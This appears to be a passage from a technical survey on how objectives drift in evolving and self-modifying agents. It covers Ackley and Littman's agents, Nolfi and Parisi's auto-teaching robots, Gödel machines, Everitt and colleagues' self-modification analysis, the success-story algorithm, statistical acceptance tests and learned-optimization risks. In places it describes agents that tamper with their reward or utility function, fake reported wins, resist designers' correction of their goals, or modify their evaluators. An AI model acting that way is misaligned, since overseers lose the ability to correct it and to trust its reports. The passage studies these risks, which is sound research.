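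The researchers also trained new networks for the bodies from the joint search, to check whether fresh training explained the new networks' advantage. Performance did not change significantly, so the bodies were responsible for the poor results, not poorly trained controllers. Mertan and Cheney compare this to a first-mover advantage in business. Bodies that appear early accumulate many generations of controller improvements, and a better body that appears later has to compete with them before its own controller has adapted.

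Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, estimated the potential of every possible body on a grid of 3 by 3 cells. With four materials and at least three active cells, the grid allows 1,305,840 different bodies. They evolved a controller for each body for 300 generations and used the best score as the estimate. They then ran three searches that evolved body and controller together, 100 times each, for 10,000 generations per run.

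| Search method | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended on a body with no better neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for recently introduced lineages | 17 | 22 |
| Separate niches for different types of body | 22 | 62 |
| Protection for new bodies | 13 | 43 |

Near-optimal here means a score in the top 30 per cent of the range, which 308 bodies could reach. The last column counts the runs that ended with a body whose potential could not be raised by changing a single cell. In all other runs, at least one such change would have raised it, but the search had not kept that change. On average, a change to the body reduced a robot's immediate score much more than its potential.

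The map also made it possible to test this explanation directly. When selection used each body's estimated potential instead of its current performance, a search with half the population and a tenth of the generations consistently found near-optimal bodies. The space of bodies was therefore easy to search, and the difficulty came from judging bodies by how they performed with controllers that had not yet adapted to them. Early judgments were least reliable for the top bodies, whose ranking after the first few generations of controller training had no correlation with their final ranking.

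The estimates in the map had the same problem. After 300 generations of training, the best score for any body was 2.35. The longer joint searches then found better controllers for 94,201 bodies, and the best score rose to 5.87. The researchers updated the map, but it still gives only a lower limit on how well each body can score.

Protection for new bodies did slightly worse than the other two methods here, although it produced the best single robot. This seems to conflict with the earlier success of Cheney and colleagues. Mertan and Cheney note that their version, unlike the original, protected every changed body, without a threshold. That may partly explain the result, but the original method also worked without a threshold on robots of up to 125 cells. The earlier robots also had simple oscillating cells, while the later ones had a neural network controller with 1,417 parameters, which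 may take longer to readapt.

An alternative is to train a new controller fully for every body before judging that body. This takes far more computation, and Mertan and Cheney found a sign that it could also miss good controllers. They took the five best bodies from their experiments and evolved new controllers from scratch for each, ten times per body. For two of the five, the new controllers got stuck well below the score from the joint search, and the researchers estimated a less than 1 per cent chance of matching it. They suggest that adapting to a series of different bodies helped the original controllers get past local optima. However, the comparison favours the joint search, because its controllers were the best from 300 runs, each with twice the computation of a run that evolved only a controller.

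## Robots that evolve their own goals and teaching signals

A robot's controller can keep learning after evolution has produced it, but learning needs a signal that separates better outcomes from worse ones. Usually the experimenter supplies this signal, but in some experiments the genome contains it. A mutation can then change what a robot learns to pursue, not only how quickly it learns, so the objective can drift even if the fitness function never changes.

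*Learning and evolution*, a survey of work that combines the two processes, explains why evolution might build a teaching signal. Selection gives each individual a single value for its whole life, such as its number of offspring. The individual's sensors supply information continuously, but only indirectly show how well it is doing. Evolution may be able to turn the sensor readings into rewards or training targets that a learning procedure can use at every step.

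### Inherited evaluations and learned actions

The classic example is a simulated world that David Ackley and Michael Littman described in 1991. Agents move around a grid with plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees to hide in. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, explains that each agent has two small neural networks. An evaluation network rates the agent's situation with a single number, and an action network determines its moves.

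1. Use the evaluation network to rate the current situation.
2. Subtract the previous rating.
3. If the rating has risen, adjust the action network to make the last move more likely in similar situations. If it has fallen, make that move less likely.
4. Use the adjusted action network to select the next move.

Suppose an agent steps toward a plant and the rating from its evaluation network rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent then becomes more likely to approach plants. If the network rated plants low instead, the same procedure would teach the agent to avoid food.

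The genome encodes the weights of the evaluation network, which stay fixed for life, and the starting weights of the action network. Learning changes the action weights, but offspring inherit the original ones. The experiment has no explicit fitness function. Agents reproduce once they have stored enough energy, and they die if they starve or a carnivore kills them.

Ackley and Littman ran this arrangement and four others 100 times each and measured how long each population survived. Learning and evolution together did best, and learning alone was almost as good. Evolution alone was hardly better than fixed random weights, and both did considerably worse than agents that ignored their surroundings and moved at random.

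The original report gave no statistical tests and left out many settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each arrangement, stopping every trial after 2,000 steps.

| Type of population | Average survival, in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
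| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The new trials confirm that learning matters more than evolution over short periods, and that evolution alone can be worse than no adaptation. Ackley and Littman suspected that a good evaluation function is easier to produce by chance than a good action function. If some agents in a random starting population happen to rate food highly, they can learn how to reach it. The evaluation network has 28 weights and the action network has 56, which is consistent with this idea, but the survival times do not test it directly.

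The form of the controller also matters. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. Average survival rose to 1,277 steps with learning and evolution, 1,149 with learning only and 1,013 with evolution only. Evolution alone did about as well with rules as learning alone did with neural networks. However, the experiment did not include fixed random rule lists, so it is unclear how much of the 1,013 steps came from evolution.

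### When good behaviour becomes innate

Two thousand steps are too few to show what happens to the inherited goals in the long run. Ackley and Littman studied this in a single population that survived for millions of steps. Mutation affected all genes equally, so a gene that changed slowly was probably one that agents needed. For comparison, the genome also contained genes that coded for nothing.

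During the first 600,000 steps, the genes for evaluating food changed the least. Agents still had to learn to approach plants, which they could do only if their evaluation network rated plants highly. After step 600,000, the genes for food-related actions changed the least, while the evaluation genes became more variable. By then, agents inherited the tendency to approach food and depended less on learning it. Over the whole run, the evaluation genes still changed more slowly than the genes without a function, so selection had not stopped acting on them.

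Biologists call this shift from learned to inherited behaviour the Baldwin effect. Learning keeps agents alive long enough for mutations to make the same behaviour innate. The innate version then spreads because it is more reliable and works from birth.

The shift also weakens the selection that keeps the goals correct. Suppose copying a genome damages the evaluation of food with probability u, and the damage reduces an agent's reproductive success by a fraction s. In a simple model of a large population, the share of agents with a damaged evaluation settles at about u/s. If u is 0.001 and the damage halves reproductive success, the share is 0.2 per cent. If innate behaviour limits the reduction in reproductive success to 0.2 per cent, the share rises to 50 per cent, although the mutation rate has not changed.

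Ackley and Littman called this effect shielding. As Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe it, a well-adapted action network protects a badly adapted learning system from selection. This is objective drift in the strict sense, because the agents' inherited goals can move away from survival while their behaviour still looks good. If the environment changed and the agents had to learn again, they would learn to pursue the wrong thing. But the genetic evidence comes from one run, so it does not show how often this happens. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, noted that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in this world or measured its strength.

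A simpler model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan (1987) shows how weak such selection can be. Each network had 20 connections, and each connection was on, off or learnable. Only one combination of settings was correct. Each network had 1,000 attempts to guess the settings of its learnable connections. Its score ranged from 20 if it needed no guesses down to 1 if it never succeeded.

With five learnable connections and the rest correct, a network needs 32 guesses on average and scores about 19.4, only 3 per cent below the maximum. Replacing the last learnable connections with inherited ones therefore improved the score very little, so selection for doing so was weak. In a later replication, learnable connections still made up about 30 per cent of the population's genes after 500 generations. Successful learning weakened the selection for innate knowledge in this model, whereas in Ackley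 and Littman's world innate behaviour weakened the selection for correct goals.

### Networks that produce their own training targets

A reward only indicates whether an action was good or bad. Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved simulated robots whose genomes supplied more detailed instructions. These auto-teaching networks consist of two parts that receive the same sensor readings. One part controls the motors. The other produces a target for each motor command, and learning adjusts the first part to reduce the difference:

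w ← w + η(t − o)x.

Here w is a weight in the controlling part, x is the sensor input, o is the current output, t is the target and η is the learning rate. The weights of the teaching part stay fixed during the robot's life. Evolution sets both these weights and the starting weights of the controlling part.

Each robot had to find an invisible target with a radius of 2 centimetres in an arena of 60 by 20 centimetres. A test consisted of ten epochs of up to 500 steps, each with new random positions for the robot and target. A robot earned 500 − k points if it found the target after k steps. If it hit a wall, the epoch ended and it earned no points. Nolfi and Parisi's main result was that the robots adapted when the walls changed from black to white.

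Nolfi and Parisi argued that the correct motor commands are not the best targets. Besides teaching the robot a response, a target changes how the robot moves, and thus what it encounters and learns from next. The evolved teaching signal has to balance both effects, so its agreement with correct behaviour is a poor measure of its usefulness.

In *Robustness in the long run*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag repeated the experiment in simulation and let the robots continue past the ten epochs used for selection. The walls alternated between dark and white from one generation to the next. Most of the resulting robots began to hit the walls repeatedly after the ten epochs. The best robots from the final populations crashed in 400 of 1,000 epochs on average. Even the most reliable one crashed in 142 epochs and seldom found the target after the first ten. Another started crashing as soon as the ten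 epochs ended.

This can happen because the controlling part of the network moves steadily toward the teaching part, but selection acts only on the beginning of that movement. Suppose a weight starts at 1, its counterpart in the teaching part is −1, and learning closes 0.5 per cent of the gap in each epoch. After ten epochs the weight is still about 0.90. After 139 epochs it has changed sign, and the robot may turn toward a wall instead of away from it, even though neither the teaching part nor the fitness function has changed. Moving toward the teaching part did no harm for the first ten epochs, but the teaching part was never a reliable description of good behaviour.

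This is the short-horizon problem again, but here the goal remains active after the evaluation used for selection has ended. Godzik and colleagues considered a test ten times longer unrealistic. When they retested the best robots, none came close to the score for which it had been selected, because results depended heavily on where the robot and the target started.

Their remedy was to have the second network predict the robot's next sensor readings instead of producing motor targets. The real readings arrive one step later, so the robot can measure the prediction error throughout its life. Learning adjusts both the prediction network and the control network to reduce this error. In eight of eleven evolutionary runs, the best robot never crashed in 1,000 epochs, and these robots continued without crashing for up to 50,000 epochs. The other three began to hit dark walls after 700 to 800 epochs.

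The prediction network still allowed some adaptation. After 100 epochs with white walls, one robot crashed when the walls turned dark, but with further learning it crashed less often and finally not at all. The comparison shows the advantage of a learning signal that the outside world can correct. However, the main results count crashes, and a robot can predict accurately without finding the target. It could make its sensor readings easy to predict by staying in open space, so selection still has to reward the task itself.

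### Evolved rules for changing connections

A genome can also specify how learning works without containing an explicit goal or target. In 1990 David Chalmers evolved formulas for changing the weights of simple networks. Each formula combined the input, the output, the correct answer, the current weight and their pairwise products. The correct answers came from outside the genome, so evolution could change how the networks learned but not what counted as correct.

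A standard formula, the delta rule, scored about 98 per cent on Chalmers's measure. Evolution rediscovered it in one of ten runs, and the best evolved rules averaged about 92 per cent. They scored almost the same on tasks not used in selection. Rules that evolved on only a few tasks did well on those but poorly on new ones. Performance on new tasks improved as the number of tasks used in evolution increased, then levelled off at between 10 and 20 tasks.

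Dario Floreano and Joseba Urzelai removed the external answers. In Floreano and Urzelai, *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, the controllers ran on a physical Khepera, the small two-wheeled robot from the earlier tests of simulated noise. Each connection strength started at a small random value and changed every tenth of a second, according to

w ← w + ηΔw.

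The genome selected one of four rules for Δw. The simplest is the plain Hebb rule, Δw = (1 − w)xy, where x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. If both neurons are active, the connection grows stronger, but more slowly as w approaches 1. The other rules can also weaken a connection, for instance when only one of its neurons is active. The robot receives no reward or target during its life.

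The robot had to switch on a light by crossing a black area, then drive to a grey area beneath the light and stay there. Its fitness was the share of a 50-second test that it spent on the grey area with the light on. A robot that switched on the light but never reached the grey area therefore scored zero.

The network had 12 neurons and 144 connections. Giving every connection its own five-bit gene takes 720 bits. Floreano and Urzelai also tried giving each neuron one gene that specifies a shared rule and learning rate for all its incoming connections, which takes only 60 bits in total. They compared these controllers with one whose inherited strengths stayed fixed and another that added random noise to them. They used the noisy version to test whether any kind of change would produce the same benefit.

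Floreano and Urzelai report that robots with evolved learning rules could solve more complex tasks and were more robust to unforeseen changes than robots with conventional encoding. When they let evolution choose between inherited connection strengths and learning rules, the best robots used learning rules. Urzelai and Floreano also report in *Evolutionary Robotics* that robots with evolved rules adapted to strong changes in their environment without further evolution. Their companion experiments included moving from simulation to physical robots, where the reality gap often causes trouble.

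Because their connections start at random strengths, these robots have to learn again in every life, whereas agents in Ackley and Littman's world could inherit good behaviour and rely less on their evaluations. Floreano and Urzelai chose this design partly to prevent learned abilities from becoming innate. Selection therefore keeps testing the learning rules, and it favours robots that adapt quickly because the fitness measure includes the early part of their lives. But the test covers only 50 seconds. The rules continue to change the connections after that, and those later changes don't affect selection.

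### Rewards that differ from fitness on purpose

A difference between an agent's inherited reward and its fitness is not always drift. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the reward function that would give a simulated learning agent the highest fitness over its lifetime. In symbols, they looked for

r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(life of an agent that learns from r).

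The fitness function, F, stays the same throughout the search. The agent has no access to F and learns only from the teaching signal, r. F is an obvious choice for r, but the search found better ones.

In one of their worlds, an agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its fitness depended only on how much of its life it spent without hunger. The best reward function depended on thirst as well as hunger. Drinking has no direct effect on fitness, but an agent that receives an immediate signal about thirst learns sooner that it has to drink before it can eat.

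In another world, food lay in closed boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, so no action could increase fitness during that time. The best reward function still rewarded the agent for opening them, so it had learned how to get the food by the time any appeared. Someone who watched only the first half of its life might conclude that the agent had lost its objective, when it was learning the skill that later produced most of its fitness.

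Extra rewards for useful intermediate steps can help an agent that has limited time or a limited learning method. If the agent could work out the best behaviour immediately, no other reward could improve on fitness itself. The best reward therefore depends on the learner, the length of its life and the range of environments. A reward that helps in one environment can distract the agent in another. For example, an agent rewarded for opening boxes might keep opening them after they had permanently stopped containing food.

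Recognizing objective drift therefore requires knowing why the reward differs from fitness. Shielding lets the reward move away from fitness because mistakes now do little harm. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the reward differs from fitness because the difference makes agents fitter. Inspecting the reward function alone cannot distinguish these cases. A better test is to train new learners on the reward, measure their fitness over full lifetimes, and compare it with that of learners rewarded directly for fitness.

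### Robots that spread their own genomes

In all these systems, a central program can still run the selection. Robots that must work for long periods in unfamiliar places could instead carry out evolution among themselves. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues (2012) developed a minimal version of this, mEDEA, in *Environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation in a population of autonomous robotic agents*. In mEDEA, each robot follows the same procedure.

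1. Run the controller encoded in the current genome, and broadcast this genome to robots nearby.
2. Store the genomes received from other robots.
3. After a fixed time, discard the current genome and select one of the stored genomes at random.
4. Mutate it and use it for the next period.

The procedure has no fitness function and chooses among stored genomes at random. Selection still occurs, because a genome whose robot meets many others ends up in more memories. If moving uses no energy, robots can spread their genomes just by travelling and meeting others. If they need energy to keep moving, they also have to collect it. In simulations that switched from the first condition to the second, the population adapted. The researchers also ran the algorithm on 20 physical e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots.

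The drawback is that this process favors a task assigned by the user only if doing it helps genomes spread. Suppose robots that collect pucks meet six others in each period, while robots that only roam meet nine. The ratio of roaming genomes to collecting genomes then grows by a factor of 1.5 per period, or about 58 over ten periods. Selection is still working correctly, since it acts on survival and reproduction and not on the user's objective.

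*Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) describes MONEE, a system in which the environment determines which robots survive and spread their genomes. Robots transmit a record of their task performance along with their genomes, and genomes with better records are more likely to become parents. In experiments with 100 simulated e-pucks, the robots evolved to work on their task without losing their ability to operate in the environment.

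One assigned task can also displace another. If the environment favours specialists, selecting robots on total work may lead nearly all of them to choose the task that yields more. Haasdijk and colleagues added a market mechanism that makes work on the neglected task more valuable. In a simplified example, the robots collect 900 green pucks and 100 red ones, and each puck is worth one divided by the total collected in its colour. A robot with nine green pucks then scores 9/900, or 0.01, while a robot with two red pucks scores 2/100, or 0.02. As more robots collect red pucks, this advantage shrinks. The mechanism can spread effort more evenly across the tasks, but the user still has to decide whether an even division is desirable.

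Evolution on board a robot also makes scores less reliable. If one robot tests several controllers in turn, each starts where the previous one stopped, so a good controller may begin stuck in a corner. Eiben, Karafotias and Haasdijk (2010) tested self-adaptive mutation for this kind of evolution. A lucky starting position can make a controller succeed and its inherited step size look useful. Separating useful step sizes from lucky ones therefore requires repeated tests of the same controller, which leave the robot less time to test new controllers or do its work.

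## Rules for accepting a change to oneself: proof, forecast or measured reward

Some designs let a program alter its own code or behaviour and give it a rule for deciding which changes to make or keep, whereas an evolving candidate has no such rule for its mutations.

| Rule | Input | Test | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind selection | A random change | Does the changed candidate survive? | The fitness function stays fixed if candidates cannot alter it, but inherited goals can drift |
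| Proof | The program's code, axioms about its world and a formal goal | Does the change provably raise expected utility? | The goal changes only if the old goal provably favours the new one |
| Forecast | A model of the world and of the agent's later behaviour | Does the predicted future have a higher value? | Depends on which goal the agent uses to value the future |
| Measured reward | A record of rewards and times | Has reward per unit of time risen since the change? | The reward signal remains the standard, whatever it measures |

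### Proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the strictest of these rules. A Gödel machine starts with one program that acts in the environment and another that searches for proofs. It also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function u, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that

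u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code).

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new code, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

A machine that keeps its current code can still change it later, because the proof searcher may later find a better rewrite. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step. Rewrite A takes 100 steps to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and then yields 1.2 points per step. The total is 1,080 points, compared with 1,000 for never changing. But if the current searcher would find rewrite B after 50 steps, with the same installation time and 1.5 points per step, waiting is worth 50 + 850 × 1.5 = 1,325 points. If installing A would rule out B, the inequality is false for A, so it cannot be proved from sound axioms.

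Schmidhuber's theorem generalizes this. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The rule therefore avoids greedily selecting for quick gains, but it does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

Some useful rewrites may be impossible to prove useful, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. On a real computer, limited time and memory are a more immediate obstacle. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time equal to its probability. If the right program has 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, its probability is 10⁻²⁰, and the search may take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine could rewrite its searcher to reduce this factor, but it would first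 have to use the slow searcher to find a proof for that rewrite.

Löb's theorem also limits what the machine can prove about its future versions. A consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true, so an agent has trouble justifying a successor that will act on proofs from the same system. *Tiling Agents*, an encyclopedia entry about agents that create versions of themselves, calls this the Löbian obstacle. One workaround is to give each successor weaker axioms that the current axioms can prove consistent, but every rewrite then reduces what the agent can prove. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an opposite error. In its logical model, a naive way of trusting future versions lets an agent put off an important task forever, because each version can rely on a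 later one to do it.

Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the inequality covers every later rewrite that the current one makes possible. This answers the worry that a good rewrite might lead to a bad one, but not the Löbian obstacle, which concerns how often the machine can find such a proof.

A Gödel machine may replace even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. This rule protects the formal goal, whether or not that goal captures what the designer wanted. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine whose environment lets it maximize reward by endlessly repeating an action that activates its pleasure centre may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

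### Forecasts and the goal that judges them

An agent that cannot prove what a change will do may still predict its effects. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that such predictions protect an agent's goals only under certain conditions. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 in every situation.

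Suppose ten games remain and each win is worth 1 point. The agent would win six with its present goal but only one with the new goal, because all moves would then be equally good and it would play carelessly. The value it assigns to the change depends on which goal it uses to score future games and on how it expects to play.

| Type of agent | Goal that scores the future | Expected play after the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
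|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference here | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As good as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Careless | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because it will then count every game as a success. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may change its goal or damage its own code by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal.

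Everitt and colleagues proved these results for a general class of agents. For a hedonistic agent, setting its utility to the maximum is always optimal. Self-modification never affects the value an ignorant agent calculates. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy adopts only policies that are equally good by its original utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. This holds even if the utility function doesn't penalize self-modification.

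Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers expected utility, or modify itself so that it no longer learns about human values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to construct goals that can be updated through designated channels. An agent with such a goal behaves as if its original goal would persist through these updates, so it has no reason to prevent them. The construction also removes the incentive for deliberate self-modification.

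The proof for realistic agents covers changes to the utility function but not changes to the information that function receives. The chess agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

### Small errors in choosing a successor

Everitt and colleagues assumed agents that always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that make small mistakes. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ below 1, so the greatest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). An agent whose choice costs at most ε of this discounted total can replace itself with a version that later performs much worse. By step t, its loss of future value can reach

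min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)·δ at the start, so a very large loss can seem small if it is far enough in the future. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the greatest possible total is 100, and the loss can reach about 0.27 by step 100, about 15 by step 500 and the full 100 by step 689. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the agent can lose everything by step 45. An agent that cannot modify itself and keeps within this margin of error never loses more than ε.

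Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or a discount factor that is too low. Their losses do not grow over time, because these agents never make a change that looks worse by their nearly correct knowledge. The losses can still be considerable. If γ is 0.99 and the agent's predictions are off by at most 0.1 percentage points at each step, the upper bound on the loss from wrong beliefs is about 18 of the 100 points.

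These are worst-case limits, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this way. In their model, the agent can make any change at any time, and humans cannot correct it. A different pattern of errors, such as rare large ones, might produce different results. But the analysis shows that Everitt and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to agents that are only almost optimal.

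### Undoing changes that do not pay

A learner can also make a change and check later whether its rewards have risen. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) presents the success-story algorithm, which does this throughout the learner's life.

1. Record the current time and the total reward so far. As changes replace parts of the policy, save the old parts on a stack.
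2. At the next evaluation, calculate the average reward per step since the latest record and since the record before it.
3. If the average since the latest record is not higher, restore the old parts of the policy, delete that record and repeat the comparison with the next one down.
4. Otherwise, keep the remaining changes and continue.

If R(t) is the total reward by time t, and t₁ to tₖ are the times of the surviving records, each evaluation ensures that

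R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ).

Suppose a learner makes change A at step 100, change B at step 200 and change C at step 300. At step 400 its total reward is 120.

| Starting point | Total reward at that point | Average reward per step up to step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life | 0 | 120/400 = 0.30 |
| Change A | 10 | 110/300 = 0.37 |
| Change B | 30 | 90/200 = 0.45 |
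| Change C | 80 | 40/100 = 0.40 |

The algorithm undoes C because the average reward per step since C is lower than the average since B, even though it is higher than the lifetime average. B stays because the average since B (0.45) is higher than the average since A (0.37), and A stays because the average since A is higher than the lifetime average (0.30).

The average since A includes rewards earned after B, so A gets credit if it made B possible or more useful. Selection based on a single generation cannot give this credit. But the algorithm has to keep A through the earlier evaluations. If the learner had earned only 5 points between steps 100 and 200, its average since A would have been 0.05, compared with 0.075 over its whole life. The algorithm would have undone A at step 200, even if A would have led to large gains later.

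To allow for delayed rewards, Schmidhuber and colleagues let the learner's policy influence when evaluations take place. The policy can postpone the evaluation of its own changes, but a longer wait also gives a harmful change more time to do damage.

In one experiment, an agent searched for programs that led it to a growing set of goals in a maze. Whenever a program succeeded, the agent became more likely to use its instructions again. With the best learning rate for each method, the agent completed the whole sequence in 873,000 steps with the success-story algorithm and 1,820,000 without it. At the end, 63 changes to the instruction probabilities were still in effect with the algorithm and 996 without it. The algorithm helped partly by undoing changes that fitted an earlier goal too closely. It also worked at every learning rate tested, while the agent without it often failed at high rates.

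In another experiment, the instructions that changed the policy were themselves part of the policy. The system learned a series of increasingly difficult functions, ending with (x + y − z)⁸. Of about 500,000 changes it made to itself, only about 200 remained at the end. It used self-modifying instructions much more often early on than when there was little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues compare this pattern to Schwefel's self-adjusting mutation rates. They estimated that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials, compared with about 10⁸ for their system. But much of this advantage came from starting with easy functions, and they did not report the same experiment without the success-story algorithm.

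The algorithm has only one life in which to judge each change. If the environment becomes easier just after a harmful change, rewards may rise and the algorithm may keep the change. It also judges changes only by measured reward, which can differ from what the designer intended. If a change lets the chess agent exploit a bug that reports false wins, the agent's reward rises and stays high, so the algorithm keeps the change. Eurisko's H59, the heuristic that gained credit for other heuristics' discoveries, would pass the same test if that credit counted as reward.

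### Statistical tests instead of proof

Testing a change repeatedly before adopting it reduces the influence of luck. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that edits its own code, also uses empirical tests instead of proofs, but Wu, Yin and colleagues limit the chance of ever accepting a change that does not improve performance.

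Their method compares each proposed version with the current one on new test cases. If the total chance of a wrong acceptance may be at most 5 per cent, the k-th test can use an error limit of

0.05/(k(k + 1)).

The limits add up to no more than 5 per cent, however many tests the system runs. The first test has a limit of 2.5 per cent and the tenth about 0.045 per cent. Stricter limits require more evidence. By one of their formulas, about 51,000 paired comparisons are enough to give a true improvement of 2 percentage points an 80 per cent chance of acceptance in the first test, and about 82,000 are enough in the tenth. More efficient tests may need fewer.

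In a controlled numerical task, they compared this method with a simple rule that adopted any version that did better on eight sampled problems. In 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs at one of two accuracy settings, the simple rule accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. That figure counts changes that had no effect as well as harmful ones. Evidence from neural networks is much more limited. In a short image-classification run, the method accepted one new version and rejected the next.

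The guarantee holds only if the system cannot change the evaluator, the test data or the record of error limits. If it could, a test result obtained under the old rules would no longer justify the change. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that ordinary validation works when the range of possible models is fixed in advance and their capacity is limited. Self-modification can expand that range, so a change that raises the current score may make later scores less reliable.

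In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) limit the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting even one. Later tests can therefore be less strict if the system has already accepted many changes. They tested their method, TRUST, on language-model agents that edited their own prompts, tools and other supporting software. Under a rule that accepted any change that raised the validation score, 45.59 per cent of accepted changes actually made the agent worse, compared with 2.78 per cent under TRUST. Agents using TRUST gained 24.84 percentage points on average, more than those using the other statistical rules.

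The mathematical guarantee depends on an assumption about how much repeated use of the same validation tasks inflates scores. The user can also set a tolerated loss for each change. If that tolerance is half a percentage point, twenty accepted changes could each lose slightly less than that, for a total of almost ten points, without any counting as an error.

### Evolution as evidence about learned goals

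All these rules start from a given goal or reward. If training has produced an agent with goals of its own, they may differ from the training objective, and a realistic agent would then protect the wrong goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that training uses to select a model from the objective that the model may learn to pursue. If the two lead to similar behaviour in training, the model can perform well there and then act differently in new situations. Similarly, natural selection favoured reproductive success in humans, but people pursue many other goals and often choose to have few or no children.

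Others have predicted a "sharp left turn", a sudden rise in AI capabilities, by analogy with human evolution. They argue that evolution produced human brains, which then learned and invented far faster than evolution could improve them, and that AI training might similarly produce an inner process that advances much faster than training. Pope (2023) rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

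Pope's argument depends on the fact that animals learn a great deal during their lives but most of it is lost when they die, while genes change slowly. Human culture prevented much of this loss by passing knowledge between generations. AI training updates the network's weights directly, so there is no comparable body of lost learning to recover. Pope argues that to reproduce the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learning process whose objective ignored human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

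Critics dispute Pope's account of biology. Animals also pass on information through parental teaching, imitation, chemical signals and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If such channels evolve easily and often, human culture may have removed less of a bottleneck than Pope assumes. Others have asked whether language models that reason at length now resemble a two-level process, because training shapes how they reason and much of the search then happens during that reasoning.

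*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that even if Pope has fully explained one event in human history, it does not follow that we can learn nothing about AI from evolution. The same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. A more basic objection to the comparison is that evolution has no purpose, so it had no objective for humans to depart from.

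That objection limits what human history can show about AI developers losing control of their systems, but what people came to want still differs from what selection favoured. Pope's argument is mainly about the speed of capability gains, and Hubinger and colleagues' concern about learned goals could be correct even without a sharp left turn.

Ackley and Littman's agents, whose evaluations drifted, and Nolfi and Parisi's self-teaching robots are more direct evidence than human history that selection for performance can leave a learner with an unreliable goal or teaching signal. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in large neural networks, because selection in the experiments acted on whole genomes, while AI training usually adjusts individual weights using gradients.

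## Program search with language models and the weaknesses of its scorers

A newer kind of search, in which a language model writes the mutations, again selects on whole candidates. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and many researchers use OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart. Both evolve programs and depend on an evaluator that can score thousands of them without human help.

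### The loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps.

1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. Put their code and scores into a prompt, together with instructions and background on the problem.
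3. Ask a language model for an edit, which lists passages of the parent's code and their replacements.
4. Apply the edit and run the evaluator on the new program.
5. Store the program and its scores in the database. A high score makes it more likely to become a parent.

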